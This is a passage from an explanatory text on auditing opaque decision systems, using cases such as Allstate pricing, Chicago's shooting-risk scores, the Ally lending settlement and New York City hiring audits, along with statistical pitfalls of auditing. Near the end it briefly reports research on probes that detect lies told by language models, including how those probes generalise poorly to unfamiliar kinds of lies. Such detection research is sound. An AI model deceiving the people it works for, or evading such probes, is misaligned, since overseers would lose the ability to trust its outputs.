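Insurers submit their pricing plans to state regulators, and parts of these filings are public. In a joint investigation with Consumer Reports (2020), journalists at The Markup searched hundreds of Allstate's filings and found a 2013 Maryland filing that included the prices of 92,792 individual policies. The Markup's *How We Analyzed Allstate's Car Insurance Algorithm* (2020) describes how they used it.

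The filing gave three prices for each policy: the current price, the price Allstate's new risk model indicated, and the price Allstate proposed to charge for the time being. Allstate told regulators it wanted to move customers gradually towards the indicated prices, to avoid "extreme premium changes" that might drive them away.

The indicated price is what makes these records so useful. It is the company's own estimate of what risk justified, so the journalists could look for a residual without building a risk model themselves. They began with a regression, which gave

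$$\text{proposed} = -34.51 + 0.94 \times \text{current} + 0.12 \times \text{indicated}$$

An extra $100 on the current price was therefore associated with an extra $94 on the proposed price, while an extra $100 on the indicated price was associated with only $12 more. A gradual change would be expected to produce some dependence on the current price. The residuals were more informative. The table applies the equation to the prices of six months of cover for two 32-year-old men from the same county.

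| | First man | Second man |
|---|---|---|
| Current price | $2,617 | $814 |
| Increase needed to reach the indicated price | 21.7% | 21.8% |
| Proposed price according to the equation | About $2,810 | About $850 |
| Price Allstate proposed | $3,140 | $854 |
| Proposed increase | 20.0% | 4.8% |

The equation is almost exactly right for the second man and more than $300 too low for the first. The first man was one of 1,831 customers, all already paying at least $1,883.97, whose proposed increases were between 9.5 and 20 per cent. Customers paying less than that would have faced increases of about 5 per cent at most, even if the risk model indicated a similar rise for them. Customers who were paying too much also gained little, since no proposed discount exceeded half a per cent. One man paid $6,149.75 when his indicated price was $1,795.52, and Allstate planned to reduce his price by $5.83.

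The Markup confirmed the pattern with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that a computer fits to the data. The tree correctly classified 99.69 per cent of the policies held back for testing as having a large increase, a small increase or no increase. The task was easier than this figure suggests, because the tree had the difference between the indicated and current prices, which nearly always shows whether a customer was due an increase. Its performance on large increases is more impressive, since it found 356 of the 366 and wrongly put only seven other policies in that category.

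Customers aged 41 to 62 were the most likely to get a large increase, so a benchmark test by age could have suggested that Allstate was targeting the middle-aged. The Markup thought it more likely that this group stood out because its members already paid the most.

The prices alone do not show why Allstate would charge big spenders more. The file has no record of which customers left, so the journalists could not test whether people with high premiums were less likely to leave. The evidence linking premiums to loyalty comes from Allstate's documents. The filing listed the current premium as an input to its "retention models", and in 2015 Allstate told Louisiana's regulators that such models estimated how likely a customer was to stay after a price change.

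Even these documents leave room for disagreement about the aim. A model that predicts which customers will leave after a price increase also predicts which will stay, so it can be used either to keep customers or to charge them as much as they will accept. But a wish to avoid sudden changes does not easily explain an increase of $522 for one man and $39 for another when both were due about the same percentage increase.

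Allstate declined to answer detailed questions, but said that its plans complied with state law and that the reporting was misleading because the Maryland plan was never used. Maryland's regulators rejected the plan as unfairly discriminatory, and Allstate withdrew it before it took effect. The records therefore show what Allstate proposed rather than what customers paid. In a letter to Georgia's regulators, Allstate denied that a similar pricing factor amounted to price optimisation.

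A separate dispute in California concerned prices that customers had paid. Expert witnesses accused Allstate of overcharging the customers it thought most loyal by about $1 billion over a decade, according to The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022). In 2024 the company settled a class action over price optimisation in the state for $25 million, according to *Federal Court Approves $25 Million Class Action Settlement* (2024) by Tycko & Zavareei, a law firm that represented the customers. The settlement does not establish that the allegations were true.

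### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

From 2012, the Chicago police used an algorithm to predict who would be involved in a shooting. In 2017, after a legal dispute with the *Chicago Sun-Times*, they released data on 398,684 unnamed people, including each person's score from 0 to 500. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, the official description of the data, defines the score as reflecting the probability of being involved in a shooting "either as a victim or an offender". A police spokesman compared the score to a credit score, according to DNAinfo (2017). Critics suspected the algorithm was a secret system for punishing people for crimes they had not yet committed.

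The police named eight attributes behind the score but kept the formula secret. Journalists approximated it by fitting a linear regression to the released data. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) reports that the score fell by about 40 points for every ten years of age. Being the victim of a shooting or assault raised the score much more than a weapons arrest did, and gang membership hardly affected it.

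The reproduction had an R-squared of 0.98, according to Nieman Lab's *Holding algorithms (and the people behind them) accountable is still tricky* (2018). This measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \hat s_i)^2}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}$$

where $s_i$ is a person's actual score, $\hat s_i$ is the reproduced score and $\bar s$ is the average score. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and a value of 0 means that the reproduction does no better than giving everyone the average. At 0.98, the typical error is about 14 per cent of the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation were 60 points, the typical error would be about 8 points.

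The task was easier than the figure suggests, because age alone accounted for about 89 per cent of the variation in the score, as Posadas (2017) found in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* She also pointed out that the police supplied one influential input, a number for each person's "trend" in criminal activity, without explaining how they calculated it. The journalists could measure this number's effect on the score without knowing what it meant.

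Later evidence broadly supported the reproduction. The algorithm's lead researcher told The New York Times that the newest version no longer used gang membership or drug arrests, which fits the small weights the journalists had found for them. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the same eight attributes for the version the journalists had studied.

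The advisory also conflicts with an outside finding, Posadas's count of more than 130,000 people on the list who had never been arrested. The Inspector General found that everyone with a score had at least one arrest in the four years before the calculation. The released file may have counted only certain kinds of arrest, a detail that an outsider could misunderstand even after reproducing the score very accurately.

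#### Why the formula did not reveal the purpose

A risk score predicts what will happen to someone, but the objective depends on how the police use it. Suppose two cities use the same formula. One sends social workers to the 1,000 people with the highest scores, and the other asks prosecutors to seek longer sentences for them. Their score files would look identical, so even a model that fit the scores with an R-squared of 1 could not distinguish the two objectives.

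Chicago's Inspector General found that the police used the scores to help choose people for visits that offered social services, and that commanders may also have used them to select people for a programme of tougher prosecution. The police also included scores in their strategy against gangs and, from 2015, in arrest reports. Several officers, including a bureau chief, believed that the scores were only for the visits, although the department's directives described other uses. One district commander estimated that about 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the police had identified only 16.3 per cent as gang members. The scores may have had no single purpose for the journalists to discover.

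The released data at least made it possible to check what the police had claimed about the predictions. More than a third of the people with the maximum score were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016, so the score did identify people at high risk. But the police chief had said that about 1,400 people were responsible for much of the city's violence, and The New York Times found that the 1,400 with the highest scores accounted for less than 20 per cent of its gun violence. The score combined the risk of being shot with the risk of shooting someone, so it could not show whether the police cared more about protecting people or catching them. The police ended the programme in November 2019.

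### What each check required

The four cases differ in what the investigators could see and in what settled the question.

| Case | Scores | Outcomes | What settled the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care algorithm | Yes | Health and cost | Scores and outcomes, confirmed by the training target |
| Apple Card | Credit data, for the regulator only | None reported | The bank's applicant data and policies |
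| Allstate | The insurer's own risk-based price | None | Allstate's description of its retention models |
| Chicago | Yes | Shootings and murders | Police directives and interviews |

Only the health-care records were nearly enough to identify the target without a document, because the researchers had measurements of both the stated target and the real one, and the relationship between the two differed by race. If Black and white patients had cost the same at every level of health, comparing the two groups would have given no sign that the algorithm predicted cost.

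Allstate's file had the equivalent of a score but no outcomes. This was enough to show that risk did not explain the proposed increases, but linking them to customer loyalty required the company's documents. Chicago's file had both scores and outcomes but no record of what the police did to the people on the list, so the journalists could not determine the list's purpose from the file, however accurately they reproduced the formula. In the Apple Card case, the public had only a few decisions and no credit histories, and reached a conclusion that the regulator's much larger dataset did not support.

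These four cases are not a fair sample of hidden objectives. Outsiders could check them because a hospital shared its data, a regulator opened an investigation, an insurer had to file its prices and a newspaper fought for the release of a police database. The operators had also written down most of what the investigators needed. An operator deliberately hiding an objective would be unlikely to describe it in a public filing. None of the cases shows whether decision records could expose an objective left out of such filings.

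## How often these methods accuse wrongly

Most of the outsiders in those four cases started with a suspicion about one system. A regulator or newspaper might instead screen a whole industry, in which most systems probably have no undisclosed objective. Even a fairly accurate test can then produce more false positives (systems wrongly found to have an undisclosed objective) than correct findings.

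### When hidden objectives are rare

Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 lending models, and 50 of them serve a hidden objective. Its test has 80 per cent power, which means that it flags 80 per cent of those 50. The test also has a 5 per cent error rate, so it flags 5 per cent of the 950 innocent models. The regulator makes 40 correct accusations and about 48 false ones. In general,

$$\text{share of accusations that are correct} = \frac{\pi \times \text{power}}{\pi \times \text{power} + (1-\pi)\times\alpha}$$

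where $\pi$ is the share of models with a hidden objective and $\alpha$ is the error rate. The regulator could use a stricter threshold, but that would also reduce the power of the test.

| Test | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share correct | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% error rate, 80% power | 40 | About 48 | 46% | 10 |
| 0.5% error rate, 50% power | 25 | About 5 | 84% | 25 |

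Nobody knows $\pi$ beforehand, but a regulator can estimate it from the number of flagged models. If all 1,000 models were innocent, the first test would flag about 50. Each model with a hidden objective raises the expected number of flags by 0.75, because the test flags it 80 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. A regulator that sees 88 flags can therefore estimate that about 50 models have a hidden objective. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the regulator's figure for the test's power, which varies with how strongly the hidden objectives affect decisions.

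Other evidence can make an accusation much more likely to be correct. If a whistleblower's report establishes a 50 per cent chance that one lender has a hidden objective, and the first test then flags that lender, the accusation has a 94 per cent chance of being correct. This works only if the other evidence comes from outside the records used in the test.

### Many chances to find something

An auditor with no particular objective in mind can test many possible ones. Five objectives, six ways of grouping applicants and eight sets of controls allow 240 analyses of the same lender's records. If the lender is innocent and chance is the only source of error, about 12 will be significant at the 5 per cent level. An auditor who reports only the most striking result will have a convincing case against an innocent lender, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone.

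The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 10 tests, each result would need a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5 per cent, but it misses many real effects.

Limiting the false discovery rate, as Kline and colleagues did when they singled out employers, is less strict. In the standard procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, the auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

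$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $k$ is its place in the list and $q$ is the acceptable share of false discoveries. That result and all those before it count as discoveries. Suppose 10 tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, and five others above 0.2. With $q$ at 5 per cent, the limits for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the auditor keeps the first three results. The uncorrected threshold would have kept five, and the simplest correction two.

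These corrections work only if the auditor counts every test. An auditor who runs 240 analyses but corrects only for the 10 in the final report has corrected for very little. Pre-registration addresses this by having the auditor publish the hypothesis, groups, controls and threshold before looking at the data. This is hard to enforce for public mortgage records, because anyone could have looked at them already. The auditor could instead explore one year's file and register a test for the next year's file before it exists.

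A lender's expert can also try dozens of sets of controls and report the one that makes the gap disappear, so a regulator should ask both sides to commit to their controls in advance.

### Why large samples do not help

More records reduce the errors that come from chance, but they do nothing about omitted-variable bias. Suppose a lender treats two groups identically and denies about 10 per cent of applicants. A factor missing from the records raises the chance of denial by 10 percentage points, and is 5 points more common in one group. That produces a gap of $0.10 \times 0.05$, or half a percentage point. With 500,000 applications from each group, the standard error of the gap is

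$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}{500{,}000}} = 0.0006$$

or 0.06 points. The gap is more than eight standard errors from zero, so chance is no longer a believable explanation. With 5,000 applications from each group, the standard error would be 0.6 points and the same gap would usually pass unnoticed.

The 5 per cent error rate in the screening example therefore applies only if all errors are due to chance. If 300 of the 950 innocent lenders each had a gap like this one and half a million records per group, the regulator would flag nearly all 300, plus about 33 of the other 650 by chance. Even if it also caught all 50 real cases, only 13 per cent of its accusations would be correct.

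With this much data, the auditor has to argue from the size of the gap and how hard it would be to explain away. One approach is to estimate the largest gap that a realistic missing factor could cause, say 1 point, and test whether the observed gap exceeds that instead of zero. The half-point gap would fail this test, while a 3-point gap would pass. To explain a 3-point gap, a missing factor might have to raise the denial rate by 30 points and be 10 points more common in one group. The sensitivity analysis by Lewis-Faupel and Tenev follows similar reasoning.

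Setting a minimum gap size can exclude small gaps that are real and affect many people, since half a percentage point of 500,000 applicants is 2,500 people.

### Guessing race from names and addresses

An auditor may also have the wrong data about who belongs to which group. US lenders generally cannot ask applicants about race except for mortgages, so regulators studying car loans or credit cards have had to guess it. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes its method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and places:

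$$\text{probability of belonging to group } j = \frac{n_j\,a_j}{\sum_k n_k\,a_k}$$

Here $n_j$ is the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to group $j$, and $a_j$ is the share of that group who live in the applicant's area. The denominator sums over all the groups. The CFPB gives the example of someone named Smith who lives in California.

| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Product | Probability for this Smith |
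|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.8% |

The products add up to 8.06 per cent, and dividing 1.34 by 8.06 gives the 16.6 per cent probability that this Smith is Black. The CFPB uses areas much smaller than a state, which can change the probabilities far more. The method assumes that, within each racial group, surname has no connection with where people live. That assumption fails if, for example, relatives who share a name live near each other.

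The CFPB tested the method on 190,435 mortgage applicants whose race it knew. When one Black applicant and one applicant from another group were chosen at random, the method gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95 per cent of the time. Adding up the probabilities, however, gave 14,262 Black applicants when there were 11,871, an overcount of 20 per cent. The CFPB suggested that the overcount arose because mortgage applicants differ from the general population.

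Some analysts turn the probabilities into labels, for instance by assigning anyone with a probability of at least 80 per cent to the group. In the CFPB's data, this rule would have identified 39 per cent of Black applicants and 65 per cent of Hispanic applicants. It would have wrongly labelled 0.6 per cent of non-Hispanic applicants as Hispanic, but there were so many non-Hispanic applicants that these errors made up 13 per cent of those labelled Hispanic. A 5 per cent error rate can make most accusations false for the same reason.

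### Which way the errors push

Wrong guesses about applicants' groups can make a gap in approval rates look larger or smaller. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each. The rich one has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70 per cent for the advantaged group and 30 per cent for the disadvantaged group. An auditor who assigns all applicants to the larger group in their neighbourhood will find rates of 100 per cent and zero.

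The auditor could instead use the probabilities as weights, counting each applicant in the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of an advantaged person and 0.3 of a disadvantaged one, or could regress approvals on the probability of belonging to the disadvantaged group. The table compares these methods in Chen and colleagues' example and in an invented one where the lender ignores neighbourhood and approves 80 per cent of the advantaged group and 60 per cent of the disadvantaged. All gaps are in percentage points.

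| What the lender responds to | True gap | Assigning the likelier group | Weighting | Regression on probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood only | 40 | 100 | 40 | 250 |
| Group only | 20 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

The regression produces an impossible approval gap of 250 points because it attributes the whole difference between the neighbourhoods to race. Weighting gives exactly the right answer in the first case but hides most of the gap in the second, where the lender does discriminate. To choose the right method, the auditor would already need to know why approval rates differ, which is what the audit is meant to determine.

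Chen and colleagues used location alone to estimate race in about 17 million real mortgage applications. Assigning applicants a race when its estimated probability passed a threshold overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Weighting applicants by those probabilities instead understated the gaps, because in most places lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

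Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found both effects in a single dataset. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their race, to average monthly car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. Premiums were $2.66 higher for Black voters than for white voters by stated race, and $3.42 higher by guessed race. Mixing up the groups would alone have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the wrong guesses followed neighbourhood patterns that were also related to premiums, which raised the estimate to $3.42. With controls for age, sex and local economic conditions, guessed race still overstated the gap by about 30 per cent.

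In small-business lending, by contrast, Greenwald and Howell (2023) report that BISG understated racial gaps in loan approval by 43 per cent. A regulator therefore cannot apply the same correction to every market.

More data of the same kind would not solve the problem either. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that guessed membership alone is generally not enough to identify a disparity. For example, if 30 per cent of a neighbourhood's applicants are Black and the lender approves 74 per cent of all applicants there, its approval rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 13 to 100 per cent. Further assumptions can narrow the range. McCartan and Fisher describe a method that reduced errors by up to 84 per cent in a test on racial differences in party registration. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome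 among people who share the same race, location and other recorded characteristics.

### The Ally settlement

The best-known dispute over guessing borrowers' race concerns Ally, a large US car lender that worked through dealers. Ally set an interest rate for each customer based on risk, then let the dealer charge more and shared the extra revenue. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department said that more than 235,000 Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers had paid higher markups than similar white borrowers. Under the settlement, Ally had to pay $80 million in damages, about $340 per borrower, and an $18 million penalty.

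Critics objected to both the guesses and the missing controls. *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (2015), a partisan report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, contains many of their arguments and quotes internal CFPB memos. One lender had told the CFPB that the method identified only 18.9 per cent of its known Black mortgage applicants. That figure probably refers to applicants labelled with a threshold, whereas the CFPB used the probabilities directly.

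The evidence on controls is more serious. In a 2014 memo about three other car lenders, CFPB staff wrote that controlling for credit tier, loan length and whether the car was new cut the gaps for Black and Hispanic borrowers by about half. The gaps for Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers stayed the same or grew. The CFPB had left these controls out of its main analysis. Omitting credit tier is defensible, since the lender's own rate already covered risk and dealers might exploit weak credit to charge more. But a regulator should report both estimates when the choice of controls changes the result this much.

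The critics also pointed out that a gap in markups can arise across a lender's whole business even if each dealer treats all its own customers alike. Suppose one dealer adds 2.5 percentage points to every loan and 80 per cent of its customers are Hispanic, while another adds nothing and 20 per cent of its customers are Hispanic. If they make the same number of loans and the rest of their customers are white, Hispanic borrowers pay an average markup of 2 points and white borrowers pay 0.5. The first dealer might also sell its cars for less, in which case comparing markups alone would overstate the harm.

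The CFPB defended its method mainly by arguing that the alternatives could miss real harm. In 2013 its staff compared the method, apparently a regression on the probabilities, with another lender's expert's proposal, which was similar to weighting. They concluded that their own method might overestimate racial gaps if geography explained part of the difference, and that the expert's would almost certainly underestimate them. Both conclusions match the two-neighbourhood examples. The staff considered both methods reasonable but kept their own, arguing that the risk of underestimating harm was at least as great as the risk of overestimating it. The CFPB also said that statistics based on guessed race were only one factor in its reviews.

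Distributing the settlement money raised a separate problem, because the payments went to individuals and the estimate was of an average gap. Auto Dealer Today's *House Republicans Ask Attorney General to Halt Ally Settlement Payouts* (2016) reports that, according to documents released by committee members, some cheques were going to white borrowers. Such errors were almost inevitable because borrowers' race had been guessed, and they don't show that the average gap was false.

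The settlement left the dispute unresolved because no court ruled on the estimates. In 2018 Congress overturned the CFPB's guidance on these loans but did not change the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

### Screening first and reading files second

The CFPB's worry about missing real harm applies to every safeguard in this section. Suppose a lender denies 20 per cent of western applicants and 26 per cent of equally qualified eastern ones, and the housing group has 400 applications from each district. The group has about a 52 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the 5 per cent threshold, but only about a 21 per cent chance at 0.5 per cent. Strict thresholds protect small lenders most, whether or not they are innocent, because they have fewer applications to test.

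The right threshold depends on what happens after a method flags a lender. Being wrong more than half the time is unacceptable if the result is a public accusation or a fine, but it may be reasonable if the result is further review. Regulators therefore often use statistics as a first screen and then have examiners review individual files. The examiners look for pairs of similar applicants whom the lender treated differently, and check whether the files contain a legitimate reason for the difference that the statistical analysis did not include.

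In the first screening example, the regulator flagged 40 models with a hidden objective and about 48 without one. Suppose the file review confirms 90 per cent of the real cases and clears 90 per cent of the others. The regulator then makes 36 correct accusations and about 5 false ones. The stricter statistical test produced about the same number of false accusations but found only 25 real cases.

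This improvement depends on reviewers using information that the first stage lacked. If neither the data nor the files include an applicant's cash reserves, reviewers will repeat the original mistake. They can also clear too many lenders, because almost any denied applicant has some flaw that could justify the decision, as the Boston Fed researchers found. If reviewers confirmed only 40 per cent of the real cases, the regulator would be left with 16, fewer than under the stricter test.

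Ally's checks on its dealers illustrate this risk. According to a CFPB memo quoted by the committee's Republican staff, Ally flagged 21 of about 12,000 dealers for possible gaps in markups. It then compared matched pairs of customers at those 21, which left two small dealers, and offered them voluntary training. If Ally had tested every dealer at the 5 per cent level, chance alone would have flagged about 600, so its screen was probably much stricter or could not assess most dealers.

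The Republican staff took the result as a sign that the CFPB could not find dealers who discriminated. But the 235,000 affected borrowers were spread over 12,000 dealers, or about 20 per dealer. With so few, even a dealer that consistently charged minority customers more could easily have passed. Small differences at thousands of dealers could also have added up to a real gap across Ally's loans.

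## What data an auditor needs

An auditor should check in advance whether the records contain the right fields and enough cases to support the intended claim. Most of Ally's dealers, for example, had too few affected borrowers for a reliable test.

### The fields each claim requires

In the table, "inputs" are the facts the system saw, and "score" is the system's own estimate, such as a predicted risk of default.

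| Claim | Main test | Fields required |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions differ between groups | Comparison of rates | Decision, group |
| Decisions respond to a forbidden factor | Benchmark test | Decision, group, inputs, model version |
| Groups faced different standards | Outcome test | Decision, group, outcome, time |
| The stated objective cannot explain the decisions | Check for misranked cases | Decision, inputs, outcome, time, model version |
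| Decisions serve a particular hidden aim | Residual test | Decision, inputs, score, model version, a measure of the suspected aim |
| The operator discourages some people from applying | Comparison with peers | Applicants' group or location, time, an estimate of who never applied |

The first five tests cannot run without the decision. If staff can overrule the system, the log should contain both the system's output and the final decision so the auditor can tell which produced a gap. If an applicant's group is missing, the auditor has to guess it from names and addresses, which can distort every comparison between groups. The check for misranked cases can still work because it compares applicants by risk.

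Missing inputs affect the benchmark and residual tests most, because they cause omitted-variable bias. A simple outcome test can omit most inputs, but both it and the check for misranked cases require outcomes, which even a good file has only for approved applicants. If the score is missing, the auditor may still be able to show that the stated objective doesn't fit the decisions, but will struggle to rule out unintended prediction errors as the reason.

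An auditor needs the date of each loan, which is easy to overlook. Suppose 2 per cent of a lender's loans default each year in both its western and eastern districts, but the western loans are three years old on average and the eastern loans are one year old. About 6 per cent of western borrowers will have defaulted, compared with 2 per cent of eastern borrowers. An auditor who ignored the dates would wrongly conclude that the lender had held eastern borrowers to a stricter standard.

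Records that omit the model's version number can also show a false gap between districts. Suppose one version of a model denies 10 per cent of applicants from either district, and its replacement denies 30 per cent. If the old version handled three quarters of the western applications but only a quarter of the eastern ones, the combined denial rates are 15 per cent in the west and 25 per cent in the east, even though neither version treats the districts differently.

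No decision record covers people who never applied. For them the auditor needs outside data, such as other lenders' applications or home sales.

### How many cases are enough

The number of cases depends mainly on the size of the gap. Suppose the auditor uses the customary 5 per cent threshold and wants 80 per cent power to detect a difference between denial rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. Each group then needs about

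$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

cases. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the power. For denial rates of 10 and 12 per cent, this gives

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{0.0900+0.1056}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}800.$$

A paired test uses a different formula, because only the pairs with unequal results provide evidence of a difference. If only the eastern tester is denied in a share $b$ of pairs, and only the western tester in a share $c$, the number of pairs needed is about

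$$N = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{b+c}{(b-c)^2}.$$

With $b$ at 10 per cent and $c$ at 5 per cent, that is $7.84 \times 0.15/0.05^2$, or about 470 pairs.

| Comparison | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Denial rates of 10% and 15% | 680 per group |
| Denial rates of 10% and 12% | 3,800 per group |
| Denial rates of 10% and 11% | 14,700 per group |
| Default rates of 3% and 4% | 5,300 approved borrowers per group |
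| Paired test, 10% of pairs against 5% | 470 pairs |

Halving the gap an auditor wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. With 400 applications from each district, the housing group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap only if it is at least as large as the difference between 10 per cent and nearly 17 per cent.

Matching testers greatly reduces the number the auditor needs. Suppose the lender denies both testers in another 15 per cent of pairs. The overall denial rates are then 25 per cent for eastern testers and 20 per cent for western ones. The auditor would need about 1,090 unmatched applicants in each group to detect that difference.

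These figures assume groups of equal size. If only a tenth of the applications came from the east, where the denial rate was 12 per cent, the auditor would need about 2,270 eastern applications and 20,400 western ones to detect the 2-point gap. Controls correlated with the district increase the number of applications needed by a factor of roughly $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in district that they explain. An $R^2$ of 0.2 increases it by a quarter, although controls that predict denials well can offset some of this.

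### Whether more data can replace access

An auditor who can't see inside a model may be able to compensate with more data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by varying access, data and compute together. For one task, they trained 1,650 small models that made yes-or-no decisions from five inputs, with gaps of different sizes between two groups. Another neural network, called a probe, acted as the auditor and estimated each model's gap from a batch of queries.

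The batches contained between 4 and 100 queries, and the probes had between 500 and 200,000 parameters. Some probes received only the decisions, while others also received the raw score behind each decision or the model's internal calculations. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, at least for the larger probes, and using a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points. Adding the scores or internal calculations reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. One would expect this extra access to help little, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

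The result for computing power may apply more to these probes than to audits in general. A probe has to learn to estimate a gap, but an auditor with thousands of records can calculate it on a laptop by subtracting one average from another.

Access mattered most in another task, where the probe was used to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real answer or a substitute. Goyal and colleagues measured how often a probe rated a substituted answer as more suspicious than an honest one. For probes given only yes-or-no answers, the rate was about half, no better than guessing, however many queries or parameters they had. Adding the raw score raised the rate by 8 percentage points on average, adding the model's last internal layer raised it by another 6, and adding its first layer raised it by another 5. Auditors therefore need independent checks on the records a developer supplies.

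They also trained probes to recognise lies by four language models. A probe with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer did slightly better than a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. Even with the most data and full access, probes did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data, and their average score on the same measure fell from 99 to 67 per cent. Access to internals is less useful when the auditor doesn't know what kind of deception to expect.

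These experiments used queries rather than records of past decisions. In the group-gap task, the queries were drawn at random from a fixed population, so the result should carry over fairly well to records. Records may even be better, because they describe the people the system actually judges. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000, then audited it using data on people from other states. The true gap between men and women was 1 percentage point, but the audits' estimates were off by about 13 points on average.

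### Mortgage and small-business records

Few outsiders can collect thousands of cases, so most audits depend on data that operators must record and disclose by law. For US mortgages, the CFPB decides what to publish by weighing the risk to borrowers' privacy against the public benefit. The published data contain no names, but someone could identify a borrower by matching a loan to other records. The CFPB still publishes the census tract, because without it nobody could look for redlining within a county. It withholds the credit score because it considers the score too sensitive.

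The file handles other fields in ways that are more useful to auditors. For example, it gives exact debt-to-income ratios from 36 per cent up to 50 per cent, where many lenders' limits fall, and uses bands elsewhere. But without exact dates, an outsider cannot compare a lender's decisions before and after a mid-year model change.

Some small lenders are missing from the HMDA data. Banks and credit unions with assets of $59 million or less at the end of 2025 do not have to collect data for 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Adjusts HMDA Asset Exemption Threshold* (2026).

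Lenders to small businesses will have to start collecting similar data in January 2028, but a CFPB rule published in May 2026 removed prices and reasons for denial from the required fields, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. Without prices, an auditor could not use these records to test whether a lender favoured borrowers who paid more. The rule also exempted lenders that make fewer than 1,000 small-business loans a year. The previous cutoff was 100.

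### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 gives outsiders even less data, because employers publish a summary of each audit instead of the records. The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 116 of these audits, published between July 2023 and November 2024. More than half had at least one ratio below 0.8. However, 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and Cen and Alur note that the city does not let auditors fill such gaps with guesses. If $x$ applicants have no recorded group, a group's true selection rate could be anywhere in the range

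$$\frac{\text{selected}}{\text{applied}+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{\text{selected}+x}{\text{applied}+x}$$

where "selected" and "applied" count the people known to belong to the group. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.9, and there are 50 more applicants whose sex is unknown. If they were all women and the employer rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

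By this method, 70 per cent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the method relies on an extreme assumption. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

The summaries also lacked information that an auditor would need to interpret the results. In 62 per cent of audits, the researchers could not identify the job. Missing version numbers made it hard to tell whether a year-to-year change came from the tool. The law lets an employer rely on data pooled from several companies, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from that employer. Some audits used invented test data, including applicant scores produced by a random-number generator.

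Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A missing audit therefore does not prove a violation. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this problem. Gerchick and colleagues could find published audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's system for enforcing its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's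 recommendations. Separately, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

### European rights of access

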